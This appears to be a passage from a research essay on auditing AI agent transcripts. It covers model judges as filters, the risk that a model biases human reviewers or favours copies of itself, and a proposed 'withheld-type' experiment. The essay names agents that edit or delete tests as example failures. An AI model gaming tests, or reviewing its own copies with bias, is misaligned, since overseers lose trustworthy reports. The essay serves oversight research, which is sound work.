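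Newer models also have trouble with a related skill. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

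Noticing the one important step in a long transcript is a similar skill. A model that prefers its own work could also be biased when it reviews other copies of itself. But Epoch didn't test transcript review, and models are improving quickly, so a team should compare the current model with its own reviewers on the random audits.

Even a mediocre model judge could be a useful filter. Suppose a model reads the top 10,000 runs and flags half of the ten failures and 5% of the harmless runs. That leaves about 505 runs. People who review 50 of them have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five flagged failures, compared with 5% without the filter. But if the model classifies the failure as routine and flags none of the ten, reviewers will find none of them among the filtered runs. The design therefore applies the filter to only part of the list.

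Dubois and colleagues recommend giving a model an "other" category and asking it to explain its choice, which could reveal patterns that its instructions don't mention. The model can also help people understand a transcript. Potts and Sudhof found that thorough review of a single chat transcript can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. In *Annotrace*, the model answers the same questions as the human reviewer in advance. For unfamiliar runs, hiding those answers until the reviewer has given their own would be safer, since a confident label of "routine" from the model could easily influence them.

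### The withheld-type test

An experiment could show directly whether feedback helps people find a kind of failure that none of their labels describe.

1. Collect at least 100,000 transcripts that include several confirmed types of failure, with about 20 examples of each.
2. Choose one type to withhold. Leave its examples in the data, but never show them to the reviewers.
3. Run the loop until reviewers have labeled 500 other transcripts, including examples of the other types.
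4. Rank all the unread transcripts using the labels, and record the rank to first hit for the withheld type, R₁.
5. Rank the same unread transcripts without the labels, and record the rank to first hit again, R₀.
6. Repeat the test with each type withheld in turn, using different reviewers and random subsets of the data.

Each run's result is R₀/R₁. If the first withheld example is at position 4,000 without feedback and 1,000 with it, the ratio is 4, and a reviewer reaches the failure after reading a quarter as many transcripts. If feedback moves the example from 4,000 to 8,000, the ratio is 0.5, and the reviewer has to read twice as many. The rank to first hit depends on a single transcript, so the researchers should also report the median rank of all the withheld examples.

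Both rankings must cover the same unread transcripts, since removing 500 items shortens the list even if the software learns nothing from the labels. The withheld type of failure must also be quite different from the others. If reviewers have labeled agents that edit tests, finding an agent that deletes a test is only weak evidence that the software can find new kinds of failure.

The test could also compare a version of the loop that learns only from rejections with one that also raises runs resembling confirmed failures. This would check one of the main design choices. Another version would deliberately mislabel one withheld example as "ordinary" to measure how far the other examples fall in the ranking.

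The closest existing experiment is in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*. It measured how many of the eight known types appeared in 100 reviews of the public ledger, but it withheld no types. A simulated auditor labeled four batches of 25 entries, and a neural network learned from the labels after each batch. A control version was retrained the same way without the labels. The table gives averages over three runs.

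| Ranking | Anomalies found in 100 reviews | Types found |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list, with no retraining | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Retrained without labels | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| Retrained with labels | 68.3 | 3.0 |

The labels greatly increased the number of anomalies found but not the number of types. With labels, a single type made up 79% to 91% of the hits in each run. In one run, hits for payments through a hidden bank account rose from 15 to 55, while hits for unusually high amounts fell from 46 to 9. No run found any example of four of the eight types.

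The control matters because retraining alone changed the number of anomalies from 19 to 61 in one run and from 64 to 25 in another. Three runs on one synthetic ledger are limited evidence, but they suggest that ordinary feedback mostly helps find more of what is already ranked near the top. The network learned from confirmed anomalies as well as rejections, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loop that learned only from rejections would reach more types.
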